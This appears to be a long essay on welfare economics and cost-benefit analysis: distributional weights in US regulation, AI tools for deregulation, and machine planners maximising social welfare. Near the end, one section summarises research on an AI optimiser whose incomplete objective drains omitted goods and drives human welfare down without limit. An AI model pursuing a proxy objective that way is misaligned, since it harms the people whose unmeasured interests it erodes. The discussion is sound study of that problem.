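They start from a test that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. Almost every policy makes somebody worse off, so a government that required everyone to gain would do very little. Under the *Kaldor-Hicks test*, a policy is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. If a new road is worth $10 million to drivers and costs the people living beside it $6 million, it passes, even if the residents receive nothing.

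Richard Posner, a law professor and later a federal judge, brought this way of thinking to American law in the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Economic Analysis of Law*, he held both that the rules judges have developed over the centuries are efficient and that they ought to be. By "efficient" he meant maximising society's total willingness to pay.

Posner thought wealth maximisation a better goal than happiness because people's purchases show what they will pay, while nobody can observe how happy a policy makes them. Under this goal, a desire counts only if the person can back it with money, so a thief who badly wants a car has no claim to it. Posner also argued that people implicitly consent to efficient rules. Under negligence law, for example, a driver who injures someone without being careless usually owes nothing. The victim gets no compensation, but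 if the rule makes driving and insurance cheaper for everyone, the victim gained from it before the accident and would probably have agreed to it.

The argument from consent works best when people don't know which side of a rule they will be on. Most drivers, for example, could be either the injurer or the victim. But a very poor household knows that richer households will outbid it in nearly every comparison, so it has no obvious reason to agree to a rule that counts only bids.

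The philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1980) attacked the goal itself in *Is Wealth a Value?*. He imagines that Derek, who is poor and ill, owns a book that is one of his few comforts, but would sell it for $2 because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and would pay $3 for the book on the off chance that he reads it one day. If a tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya without payment, society's wealth rises by $1. Dworkin thinks this does not make the world better in any respect, so the gain in wealth is not even a small good that a greater injustice outweighs.

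Posner's theory would normally forbid taking the book, because Derek and Amartya can bargain, and a sale is the best evidence of what the book is worth to each. He would allow forced transfers only where bargaining is impractical, as between a factory and thousands of neighbours. This is a reason to reject the tyrant's transfer, but it doesn't answer Dworkin's point, because Dworkin stipulates that the numbers are correct and the extra dollar still seems to be worth nothing in itself.

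Wealth is easier to defend as a means to other things than as an end in itself, since richer societies can pay for better medicine and schools. But its defenders must then show, case by case, that more wealth brings more of whatever matters. In the case of the hospital algorithm, using money as the objective shifted attention away from the patients who were most ill.

### What a dollar is worth to different households

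An alternative is to keep money as the unit but count a dollar for more when it goes to someone poor. The American government briefly allowed this. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews agencies' rules, tells agencies how to estimate costs and benefits in a document called Circular A-4. On 9 November 2023 it published a revision that let them multiply the dollars going to each income group by a *distributional weight*:

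$$w_i=\left(\frac{y_i}{y_{\text{med}}}\right)^{-\varepsilon}$$

Here $y_i$ is the median income of group $i$, $y_{\text{med}}$ is the national median, and $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity, which sets how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. OMB put $\varepsilon$ at 1.4. The British Treasury uses 1.3 for weights of this kind and 1.0 for comparing benefits across time.

Suppose a rule costs a household earning $200,000 a year $120 and gives $100 to a household earning $20,000. If the median income is $80,000, the calculation is:

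| Household income | Effect in dollars | Weight | Weighted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | +$100 | 6.96 | +$696 |
| $200,000 | −$120 | 0.28 | −$33 |
| Total | −$20 | | +$663 |

The rule loses $20 in unweighted dollars and so fails the Kaldor-Hicks test, but it passes easily with the weights. The poorer household's dollars count $10^{1.4}$, or about 25, times as much as the richer one's, whatever the median is. The rule passes at any elasticity above 0.08, so the exact value hardly matters in this case. An agency could report that threshold along with the result, which would show critics that using 1.0 instead of 1.4 doesn't change whether the rule passes.

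The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) defends weights of this kind as a way to make each counted dollar stand for the same amount of welfare. Leaving the weights out amounts to choosing $\varepsilon = 0$.

Opponents mostly answer that cost-benefit analysis was never meant to measure welfare. Donald Kenkel, an economist who sent OMB detailed comments on the draft, argued that the revision no longer described the standard practice of measuring efficiency. Others worried about what the weights would lead agencies to do. At an elasticity of 1.4, the rule in the example would still pass if it cost the richer household $2,500. Taxing that household and sending the poorer one a cheque would be far cheaper, since $200 in tax would deliver the $100 even if half the money were lost along the way.

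That is a strong objection if the government will pay the transfer. If it won't, the tax is as hypothetical as the compensation in the Kaldor-Hicks test, and the poorer household gets nothing. Redistribution through regulation may also lead people to work less if rules take more from them as they earn more. The 2023 guidance left this effect out, but agencies could estimate it from existing research on how reported income responds to tax rates, so it is more a reason to improve the calculation than to abandon weights.

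*Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not…* argues that the function is not society's own. It objects that the weights assume everyone gets the same welfare from the same income, and warns of large inefficiencies when agencies apply them to property. Suppose the government can afford one flood wall. It can prevent $1 million of damage in a neighbourhood where households earn $200,000, or $100,000 of damage where they earn $20,000. With the weights, the damage counts as about $277,000 in the rich neighbourhood and $696,000 in the poor one, so the government builds the wall in the poor neighbourhood. But building it in the rich neighbourhood would prevent $900,000 more damage, which is nine times the cost of the poor neighbourhood's repairs. Here again, the weights give a bad result if the rich would compensate the poor, but a defensible one if they wouldn't.

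Weights are hardest to apply to risks of death. Agencies base the value of a life saved on what people would pay for a small reduction in risk. Richer people would pay more, but agencies generally depart from pure willingness to pay by using one average figure for everybody. An agency could instead use each group's own figure and apply the weights, but every life would then count equally only if willingness to pay for safety rose with income at an elasticity of exactly 1.4. If it rose only in proportion to income, a life saved among the poorer households would count $10^{0.4}$, or about 2.5, times as much as one among the richer. The paper criticises OMB for assuming that the weights cancel out the differences in willingness to pay, instead of relying on the evidence about what people pay.

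### The return to unweighted totals

The weights were in force too briefly for anyone to learn much from them. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the revised circular applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to most final rules from 1 January 2025, and that on 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to withdraw it and reinstate the 2003 version, which OMB did in February. In April, OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) withdrew a companion circular on federal programmes, which had contained the same weights, and restored the 1992 version.

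OMB had published the formula in draft, taken public comments and asked eight experts to review it. One of those experts, Cordes (2026), still argues in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that a revision was justified, with some caveats. A new president dropped the weights despite this process. It is debatable whether that was a failure of accountability, because voters had just changed the government and the weights were a political judgement. But the reversal also restored guidance more than 20 years old on every other subject the revision had covered.

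Its effect on the treatment of the poor was smaller than the argument over it might suggest because, as *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) explains, the weights had only been optional for agencies. The 2003 circular asks agencies to describe separately how costs and benefits fall on different groups, so that officials can consider this alongside the total. On paper, the United States went from an optional formula for weighing the interests of rich and poor back to a report that leaves the weighing to officials. But an agency can write a few vague sentences about distribution, which makes it hard for a reader to tell what weight, if any, the officials gave it.

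The current administration has also given agencies numerical goals that have little to do with either version. Klawans (2026) reports in *The 7 biggest deregulation actions Trump has taken* that agencies must make ten deregulatory changes for each new regulation. The 2026 regulatory plan covers 702 rules and projects $1.5 trillion in cost savings, compared with a record $211.8 billion the year before, according to Revell (2026) in *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations*.

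Cost savings are a worse objective than wealth. Suppose a safety rule costs firms $50 million a year and prevents injuries worth $80 million to the people who would have suffered them. Repealing it adds $50 million to the savings but makes the country $30 million poorer, even by the Kaldor-Hicks test. Under the 2003 circular, agencies are supposed to estimate benefits as well as costs, so the analysis of that rule should include the lost $80 million. But the headline total excludes it, and the public hears the programme judged by that total.

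### AI in writing and cutting rules

Some agencies have used AI in this work. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk first led, had built a tool to review about 200,000 federal regulations and find those the law no longer required. According to an internal presentation, DOGE expected the tool to mark about half of them for removal. The housing department had already used the tool on more than 1,000 sections of its rules in under two weeks, and an employee there said the tool had misread the law in several places. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the transportation department planned to use Google's Gemini to draft new regulations.

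The deregulation tool assessed whether a statute requires a rule, which is much easier for a language model to check than whether the rule does more good than harm. But Congress often lets agencies decide how to achieve a broad purpose, so a regulation can save many lives even if no statute explicitly requires it. If officials treat the tool's list as a set of legal questions to look into, the tool is a fairly ordinary research aid. If they have two weeks to deal with 1,000 sections, they will probably have to accept most of its suggestions.

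Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports that by July 2026 critics feared AI would make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. Brown (2026), in *The Live, Dangerous, Lopsided Experiment of AI in Government*, describes AI as worsening the secrecy of a government already hostile to democracy. Brown was writing for the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence.

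Former federal officials warn in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) that courts may overturn agency actions in which AI played a part. American courts can strike down a rule, or the repeal of one, if the agency gave inadequate reasons or ignored an important part of the problem. This is accountability in Bovens's full sense, with a forum that can demand reasons and block the decision. An agency that let software draft its reasons after it had decided might still satisfy a court, so this check depends heavily on whether judges can see what the officials actually considered.

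### Analysis as an aid to decisions

In 1996 Kenneth Arrow and ten other economists published principles for cost-benefit analysis in the journal Science. They wanted agencies to analyse every major regulation, put numbers on effects where they could, and identify who would gain and lose. But they did not want the result to bind agency heads, who should be free to choose a rule whose expected costs clearly exceed its expected benefits, provided they explain why.

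The duty to explain matters because without it an official could commission an analysis, ignore it and say nothing. The duty makes a total in dollars the default, and anyone who departs from it has to state what the total left out. In the example of the two households, an official could approve the rule despite the loss of $20 and write that the gain went to people with a tenth of the income. Congress, a court or a newspaper could then ask whether the same official had applied that reason to other rules.

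Blomquist, in *Advice on Guidance*, takes a similar view of the weights. He thinks analysts should estimate the net benefits for each group and base their main figures on ordinary market values, so that decision-makers can see changes in efficiency and distribution and decide how much each matters. This keeps an economist's choice of elasticity from looking like a measurement. But the unweighted total remains the main figure, so the burden of justification falls on officials who depart from it. An agency could share that burden more evenly by publishing the total at elasticities of 0, 1 and 1.4. Many rules would pass at all three or fail at all three, and officials would need to defend a choice of weight only for the rest.

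### Can anyone answer for several goals at once?

The economist Michael Jensen argued that giving people several goals makes it impossible to hold them to any. Jensen helped to found agency theory, which studies how owners can get managers to act on their behalf, and Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, calls this work the cornerstone of modern corporate finance. Jensen made the argument in 2001, against the view that companies should serve workers, customers and neighbours as well as shareholders. It runs roughly as follows:

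1. Nobody can maximise two things at once, unless they always rise and fall together.
2. A manager with several goals, and no rule for trading one against another, therefore has no basis for a reasoned choice.
3. Nobody can judge that manager's performance either, because almost any decision will have served one of the goals.
4. Managers whom nobody can judge are free to serve themselves.
5. So a company needs a single score.
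6. That score should be the company's long-run market value, because society as a whole does best when each firm maximises its value, as long as governments deal with monopolies and with harms such as pollution.

The argument about judging managers is persuasive. If a clinic director is told only to care about both total life-years and the worst-off group, they can defend plan A, B or C after the fact. With hundreds of options on the Pareto front, they could justify nearly any choice.

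But a single score doesn't have to be money. The American lung score combines six goals, and anyone can check whether a hospital followed the ranking it produces. A limit can also replace a weight. An owner can tell a manager to maximise profit while keeping injuries below a certain number, and then check both. Jensen's case for accountability therefore supports any published formula. His case for money rests entirely on the last step, which assumes that somebody else will look after whatever market value leaves out.

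The hospital algorithm shows what can happen when nobody checks what a measure leaves out. Its makers set out to predict cost and did so, and an auditor who held them to that target would have found the predictions accurate for Black and white patients alike. A single measure makes it easy to judge performance on that measure, but it doesn't show which people it omits. Judging the makers more strictly by cost would only have given them less reason to look at health.

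Jensen would leave such omissions to the government, but that works only if the government uses a different measure from the firm. A regulator that also adds up unweighted dollars will tend to overlook the same people, because a household on $20,000 a year has little influence on either total.

In 2017, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales accepted that managers should work for shareholders, but questioned whether this means maximising market value, because shareholders care about more than money. Suppose a factory saves $1 million a year by dumping waste in a lake, and cleaning the lake would cost $3 million. A manager who maximises market value will dump the waste. The shareholders could spend the extra profit on the lake, but it would pay for only a third of the cleaning. If enough of them care about the lake, they would be better off with a slightly poorer company that never polluted it.

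Hart and Zingales conclude that companies should maximise their shareholders' welfare, and that managers can find out what this requires by letting shareholders vote on important questions. Managers would then report what each option would do, and shareholders would weigh the money against the lake. Jensen could reply that a vote on every decision would be unworkable and that managers might choose which questions to ask. Both are real problems, but a vote on a general waste policy would give managers a clear instruction that shareholders could hold them to.

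The vote would still exclude most of the people who live beside the lake. It would also count shares instead of people, so an investor with a thousand times as many shares would have a thousand times as much say in what clean water is worth.

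## Proposals for machines that maximise social welfare

Counting dollars or shares gives rich people more say than poor people. A social welfare function counts people's well-being instead, and some computer scientists want developers to use one for any software that affects people. In the position paper *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2026, first posted in 2025), Rosenfeld and Xu argue that machine learning should aim at welfare as well as accuracy.

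Rosenfeld and Xu give the example of a school with money to help some of its students pass an exam they need to graduate. The school trains a model on past students to predict which students the help would work for, and uses the predictions to choose new ones. They point out that even if the model is accurate, the school could still spend the money badly, because the model ignores how much each student would gain from passing. Some chosen students may not turn up, leaving places empty. If places are scarce, students who are good at looking promising may take places from others.

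Rosenfeld and Xu define welfare as a weighted average:

$$\text{welfare}=E[\,w(x)\,u(x,y;\pi)\,]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy that determines who gets what, $u$ is the benefit to a person with characteristics $x$ and outcome $y$, and $w(x)$ is that person's weight. Accuracy is a special case in which $u$ is one for a correct prediction and zero for a wrong one, and everyone's weight is one. A developer who maximises accuracy therefore assumes that a correct prediction is worth the same to everyone.

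Suppose a correct prediction is worth one unit of welfare to 90 students and 20 units to another ten, who would lose a job offer if they failed. A model that is right about all of the 90 and none of the ten is 90 per cent accurate and produces 90 units. A model that is right about 75 of the 90 and all of the ten is 85 per cent accurate but produces 275 units. Rosenfeld and Xu conclude that anyone who optimises a plain average has taken a position on how to distribute benefits, whether or not they meant to.

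This is right, but treating accuracy as a benefit makes sense only if people want the system to be right about them. A borrower who is going to default gains little from a bank's accurate forecast. The American hospital algorithm was about equally accurate for Black and white patients, but the hospital used its predictions unfairly.

The weights in the formula come from a *social planner*, who might be a government or a company's management. Rosenfeld and Xu want learning methods to offer the planner a wide range of efficient policies, whatever the planner's values. Their proposal is closer to a reporting system than their talk of maximising suggests, since the software would find the Pareto front and the planner would pick a point on it.

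They also consider keeping prediction and policy separate and combining them only at the end. They doubt this is enough, because fairness researchers found that they had to build social considerations into the learning itself. But that doesn't show that one model must both predict and weigh. Chen and Hooker kept the two steps apart in their loan experiment, which made the effect of the choice of welfare function easy to see. *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness* goes further and proposes "Key Ethics Indicators", which decision-makers can use to check an algorithm against their own values.

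### Taxes set by reinforcement learning

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), the best-known attempt to build a machine planner, simulates a small economy in which four or ten workers move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses. A house earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill. Each run lasts ten tax years. The planner sets the tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each year, and the simulation divides the revenue equally among the workers at the end of the year.

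Workers and planner both learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out actions and comes to favour those that earn more reward. A worker with $C$ coins who has done an amount of labour $L$ has the utility

$$u=\frac{C^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}-L,\qquad \eta=0.23,$$

so each extra coin is worth slightly less than the one before. Zheng and colleagues gave the planner one of two objectives:

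$$W_1=\sum_i\omega_iu_i\ \text{ with }\ \omega_i\propto\frac{1}{C_i},\qquad W_2=\left(1-\frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{Gini}\right)\sum_iC_i$$

The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is zero when everyone has the same, so $W_2$ is equality multiplied by total output. Zheng and colleagues call $W_1$ utilitarian, but it gives a worker with 10 coins ten times the weight of a worker with 100. $W_2$ also weights workers differently. With four workers, an extra coin adds 2 to the score if it goes to the poorest, 4/3 if it goes to the second poorest, 2/3 if it goes to the third, and nothing if it goes to the richest, because the loss of equality then exactly cancels the gain in output. $W_2$ also ignores how hard anyone works. Neither objective is absurd, but a legislator who had voted for "equality times productivity" might not expect it to give no weight to the richest worker's gains.

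Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which gives the best tax rate on an extra pound earned at income $z$:

$$T'(z)=\frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+a(z)\,e}$$

$G$ is the weight that society puts on people with incomes above $z$, $a$ describes how quickly the number of people falls as incomes rise above that point, and $e$ is the elasticity, which measures how strongly earnings respond to tax. With $G=0.5$, $a=2$ and $e=0.25$, the best tax rate is 50 per cent. If earnings respond twice as strongly, it falls to 33 per cent.

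In a one-step economy that fits Saez's assumptions, the planner learned almost the same taxes as his formula gives. In the trading economy with four workers, it beat the formula by 8 per cent on $W_1$ and 12 per cent on $W_2$. With ten workers, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent. An early version, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported 47 per cent more equality and 11 per cent less output than in an untaxed economy.

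The Saez formula does worse because it assumes that one person's response to a tax affects nobody else. In the simulation, a higher tax on the best builder led that worker to buy less wood and stone, which lowered prices and cut the incomes of poorer workers who paid none of the tax. The comparison was fair to Saez because Zheng and colleagues tried many elasticities and used the one that gave the formula its best score. This elasticity was about 3, while ordinary statistical estimates from the same economy gave 0.87.

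The planner's taxes were highest on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lowest on the brackets just above and below. Zheng and colleagues write that the economy is too complex for an intuitive explanation of such schedules. A government using this method could publish its objective and let voters dispute it, but would struggle to explain to a family in the middle bracket why they paid the highest rate.

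No government should use these results, as Zheng and colleagues themselves say. The simulated workers cannot emigrate, retire or vote, and their taxes do not fund schools or hospitals. They also cannot hide income, as Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) note in the journal version of *The AI Economist*, though the high earners did learn to pay less tax by shifting income between years. The planner's lead on $W_1$ shrank from 8 to 2 per cent when the economy grew by six workers, so the results are a poor basis for predictions about a country of millions.

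### Optimising for votes

Zheng and colleagues chose the planner's objective themselves. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), a team mostly at Google DeepMind, tried to avoid making that choice by training a system to win votes. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, they had people play an investment game in groups of four. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, from 2 to 10. Players could keep their coins or put them in a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent and was then shared out according to a set of rules.

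The researchers first trained neural networks to play and vote as people did. They then used reinforcement learning to find the rules that won the most votes from these virtual players, and tested those rules on new people. Each person played ten rounds under the AI's rules and ten under a rival set, then voted on which to use for a paid final stage.

| Rival rules | Votes for the AI's rules |
|---|---|
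| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Shares in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Shares in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 54.5% |
| Shares decided by human players trained for the task | 63.3% |

The AI's rules rewarded people for the fraction of their coins they gave, which helped those who started with little. Anyone who gave less than about half got almost nothing back. Koster and colleagues also trained a version on virtual players who maximised their own earnings. When players started with unequal amounts, that version paid mainly the three poorer players. The richest player then stopped contributing, and everyone ended up worse off.

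The voters judged two sets of rules they had lived under, which is much easier than assigning weights to abstract goals. But voting also has weights built in. A player who slightly prefers one set of rules counts as much as one who stands to lose heavily, and a majority can do well at a minority's expense. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest adding minority protections to the objective. They also reject "AI government" and present the method as a way to develop policies for elected representatives to decide on.

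In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) had a small language model play the planner and up to 100 workers with realistic American incomes. The danger appeared in one run where three workers elected the planner. Two of them kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off. In the main test, which had no elections, the language model's taxes scored 93 per cent higher on welfare than the actual American schedule, compared with 114 per cent for a tuned version of Saez's taxes. These percentages depend on where the welfare scale has its zero, so they don't mean that people were twice as well off.

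Other successors have varied the task. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that a language model beat Saez's taxes in a different simulation. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), the planner maximises the plain sum of everybody's returns while inferring traits that people keep private. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) moved from sharing out profits to managing a common resource that players can exhaust. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) review this research in *Deep mechanism design*. They warn that more powerful learning methods are often harder to interpret, and advise researchers to use them only where the problem warrants it.

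### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

All these planners maximise one function, and most of the functions are sums. The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic argument for doing this in 1955. It has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences between risky prospects are consistent, in the sense that the person acts as if maximising the average, or *expected*, value of some utility.
2. Society's preferences between risky prospects are consistent in the same sense.
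3. Society respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, society is too, and if everyone prefers one, so does society.

It follows that society must rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities:

$$W=w_1u_1+w_2u_2+\dots+w_nu_n$$

Suppose there are two people. By the third premise, if each person gets the same utility from two prospects, those prospects have the same social value, so each prospect can be drawn as a point with coordinates $(u_1,u_2)$. A coin toss between two prospects lies halfway between their points, because each person values it at the average of the two. By the second premise, society also values it at the average. Since this holds for any two points, the graph of social value doesn't curve, and social value is a weighted sum of $u_1$ and $u_2$ plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

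*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites the theorem to justify considering only weighted sums in the design of AI systems that affect many people. The theorem is impressive because none of its three premises involves adding anything up, but all three are open to question.

The first premise does not describe how most people actually choose, and the players in the investment game did not behave perfectly rationally either. Defenders of the premise can say that it describes how people would choose after careful thought. Someone must then decide what people would have preferred, which gives that person considerable power over the result.

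The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. If two equally ill patients need the same liver and society is indifferent about who gets it, the premise implies that society must also be indifferent between giving it to the first patient and tossing a coin. Most people think the coin toss is fairer. One can reply that receiving the liver after a fair draw is a different outcome from simply being given it, and include the fairness in the utilities. This preserves the premise, but whoever writes the objective must then remember to include every such consideration.

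Respect for unanimity, which seems the safest of the three, conflicts with the prioritarian rules that Adler prefers. Suppose a patient can have a treatment that gives a well-being of 4.5 for certain, or one with equal chances of 0 and 10. The patient prefers the gamble, which averages 5. A prioritarian who averages the square roots of the final outcomes scores the safe treatment at 2.12 and the gamble at 1.58, and so overrules the only person affected. Harsanyi's theorem cannot settle whether this is unjustified paternalism or whether society has a special reason to prevent very bad outcomes.

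People can also agree for incompatible reasons. If two towns both support a dam because each expects to get all the jobs, at least one is mistaken. The philosopher Philippe Mongin called such agreement spurious unanimity, and a planner who knows the facts seems to have little reason to defer to it.

### Who sets the weights

Even if one accepts all the premises, they don't determine the weights, because a person's utility has no natural unit. Multiplying Ann's utility by ten and dividing her weight by ten leaves every ranking the same, so saying that Ann and Bob have equal weights is meaningless until somebody puts their utilities on a common scale.

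One way to compare people's utilities is to give each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. But then someone choosing between two equally convenient clinics counts as much as someone who will die if the nearer one closes. Other methods use survey answers or the amount of risk a person would take to get something, and each produces different weights.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to avoid the problem by having an AI system maximise people's power to achieve their goals, whatever those are. Someone who can reliably attain any one of $k$ goals has a power of $\log_2k$, so two goals give a power of 1 and eight give 3. The system does not need a theory of how much Ann enjoys anything. It favours those who have least when it adds up power across people, but its designers must still choose how strongly. They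 must also draw up the list of possible goals, and a longer list of things that money can buy would make money look more empowering.

Manski (2025) writes in *What is the general Welfare?* that economists usually have to guess the welfare function that society is supposed to supply, because no society has written one down. Manski warns that they sometimes choose a function because it justifies a policy they already favour.

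Manski also defends welfare functions against the economist Amartya Sen, who thinks they are too narrow because they include only people's personal welfare. He replies that people's utilities can include a concern for justice or equality, and he recommends using people's actual preferences. He acknowledges that some people want to discriminate against others. A planner must either count that wish or stop simply following the population's preferences. Software developers who call their objective "social welfare" face the same choice.

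### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a social ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The method must work for any set of individual rankings, produce a complete and consistent social ranking, follow unanimous preferences, and rank any two options based only on how people rank those two. It must also avoid making one person a dictator.

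Majority voting shows the difficulty. Suppose three board members rank the clinic plans as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | A | B | C |
| Member 2 | B | C | A |
| Member 3 | C | A | B |

Plan A beats plan B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No plan beats both of the others, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

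Arrow's conditions use only the order in which people rank the options, so his theorem does not prove that social welfare is a meaningless idea, as is sometimes claimed. Harsanyi's sum also uses how strongly people prefer one option to another, and compares that strength between people. With this extra information, a sum of utilities can satisfy the rest of Arrow's conditions. The choice is therefore between comparing people's well-being, with the difficulties just described, and giving up one of the other conditions.

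Requiring a method to work for all possible rankings may also be too strict. If the board members disagreed only about the weight $w$ on total life-years, nobody could hold Member 3's ranking, because every weight that puts C first puts B ahead of A. Majority voting would then always produce a winner. If the members' weights were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, it would choose plan A, whereas averaging their weights gave B.

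Arrow's theorem is not an argument for reporting systems either, because a committee that votes on a report of consequences has the same problem as a machine that combines the members' rankings.

Counting strength of preference has its own problem, because people gain by exaggerating. Rosenfeld and Xu point out that users who want accurate predictions will overstate how much they need them. Wojtowicz and colleagues study methods that remove this incentive. One lets a randomly chosen person decide each case, so nobody benefits from lying. But if most people have a weak preference and a few would suffer badly if it were satisfied, the majority usually gets its way, and the loss of total welfare can be arbitrarily large.

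### Goods without a common scale

A welfare function also requires any two outcomes to be comparable. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz gave a test for cases where they are not. Suppose a ministry can build a hospital wing or save an ancient wood, and thinks neither is better. If the two were equally good, a slightly larger wing would be better than the wood. If the ministry thinks even the larger wing is neither better nor worse than the wood, the original options were not equal, and Raz calls them incommensurable. A single score cannot represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

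Manski describes an approach, favoured by some philosophers, in which society first rules out policies that are unacceptable in themselves, such as those that violate rights, and then weighs the consequences of the rest. He finds that these philosophers rarely discuss real policies, where the difficulty is often deciding how much risk of a violation to accept.

A common reply is that anyone who chooses consistently acts as if they had assigned weights to outcomes. Suppose a government pays $50 million to save one life through a rail safety programme but refuses to pay $1 million per life for better ambulances. By moving the money, it could save 50 people instead of one. Officials who refuse to put a number on life still make this trade-off, and 49 more people die as a result.

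This is a strong reason to check whether decisions are consistent with one another, but it does not show that officials must fix the weights before they see the options. They can choose, work out the weight their choice implies, and apply it to the next case or explain why that case differs. Consistency also does not show which weights are right, since a government that valued every life at $1 would be consistent.

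Peter Eckersley, then research director of the Partnership on AI, used *population ethics* to argue against fixed objectives in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019). Population ethics compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Here is a version of a paradox due to Derek Parfit, with invented numbers:

| World | People and their well-being | Total |
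|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 |
| A+ | The same 1,000 people at 101, and 1,000 more at 10 | 111,000 |
| B | All 2,000 people at 60 | 120,000 |

Population A+ seems better than population A, because the original people are better off and the added people have lives worth living. Population B seems better than A+, because it has more total well-being and shares it equally. Yet many people think A is better than B, where everyone is much worse off than the people in A. These judgements form a circle, so any complete ranking must reject at least one. Accepting that B is best and repeating the steps leads to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living.

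Philosophers have proved several theorems of this kind, and Eckersley concluded that systems making high-stakes decisions about people should not have a single exact objective. He proposed uncertain objectives instead, such as a set of possible rankings with a probability for each. This limits how confident the system can be in the three judgements, because every ranking conflicts with at least one of them. Their probabilities of being wrong therefore add up to at least one, so at least one judgement has a one in three chance or more of being wrong.

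The argument is strongest for policies that affect who will be born, such as those on climate change. It doesn't apply to the British liver score, which ranks existing patients, because this paradox doesn't arise when the population is fixed. Eckersley's remedy is more widely useful. If a health authority thinks $w$ is between 0.5 and 0.8, its software can rule out clinic plans C and D and leave the board to choose between A and B. But if the software averages over the uncertainty and picks the winner itself, it chooses B, exactly as it would with $w$ fixed at 0.65, so the uncertainty makes a difference only if the software passes the close cases to people.

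### When the objective leaves something out

An objective can fail even when everybody agrees about values. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell study a machine whose objective includes only some of the things people care about. Because everything people care about competes for limited resources, a machine that keeps optimising takes resources from whatever the objective omits until those goods are as low as they can go. The paper also gives conditions under which people's overall welfare then falls without limit.

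Suppose two goods share a budget of 10, true welfare is $\ln x+\ln y$, and the machine's objective includes only $x$:

| $x$ (in the objective) | $y$ (left out) | True welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |
| 9.9999 | 0.0001 | −6.91 |

The incomplete objective works well at first because people had too little of $x$. A trial that stopped at 5 would look like a success, so the mistake is hard to notice. The last step adds almost nothing to the machine's score but does great harm.

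Welfare falls without limit only because the function uses a logarithm, which suits something people cannot do without, such as clean water. With square roots, welfare would fall only from 4.47 at the best point to 3.16 when $y$ ran out. The result also assumes that the machine can keep shifting resources away from $y$. A liver formula that ranks patients on a list can do far less damage than a system that can redirect a whole budget.

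Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to require the machine to leave everything outside its objective unchanged. It then does no harm, but it also forgoes every improvement that would reduce any of the omitted goods. In the example, it could never leave the first row. The machine would also have to measure goods that its objective omits.

The other remedy is to let people revise the objective as they see the results. This works if they notice the loss and act before it becomes severe. American officials corrected the lung score's treatment of blood type after about six months, while British officials took four and a half years to recalculate the liver score's estimates for cancer patients. A person choosing from a report can also overlook a missing column, but has a chance to notice it at each decision.

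### Welfare with limits on harm

Wojtowicz and colleagues use constraints to protect people instead of omitted goods. They maximise a weighted sum of everyone's welfare on condition that nobody's welfare falls below a floor $b_n$:

$$\max\ \sum_nw_nU_n\quad\text{subject to}\quad U_n\ge b_n\ \text{for every person } n$$

They measure $U_n$ against a system that picks answers at random, so a floor of zero means nobody would be better off with random choices. The same method works for groups, with a floor on each group's average.

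They prove that such a floor acts as extra weight. The best policy maximises an ordinary sum with weights $w_n+\eta_n$, where $\eta_n$ is zero for anyone above their floor and can be positive only for people exactly at it. The floor and everyone's preferences determine $\eta_n$, so officials can debate how much harm is acceptable and let the software calculate the extra weights.

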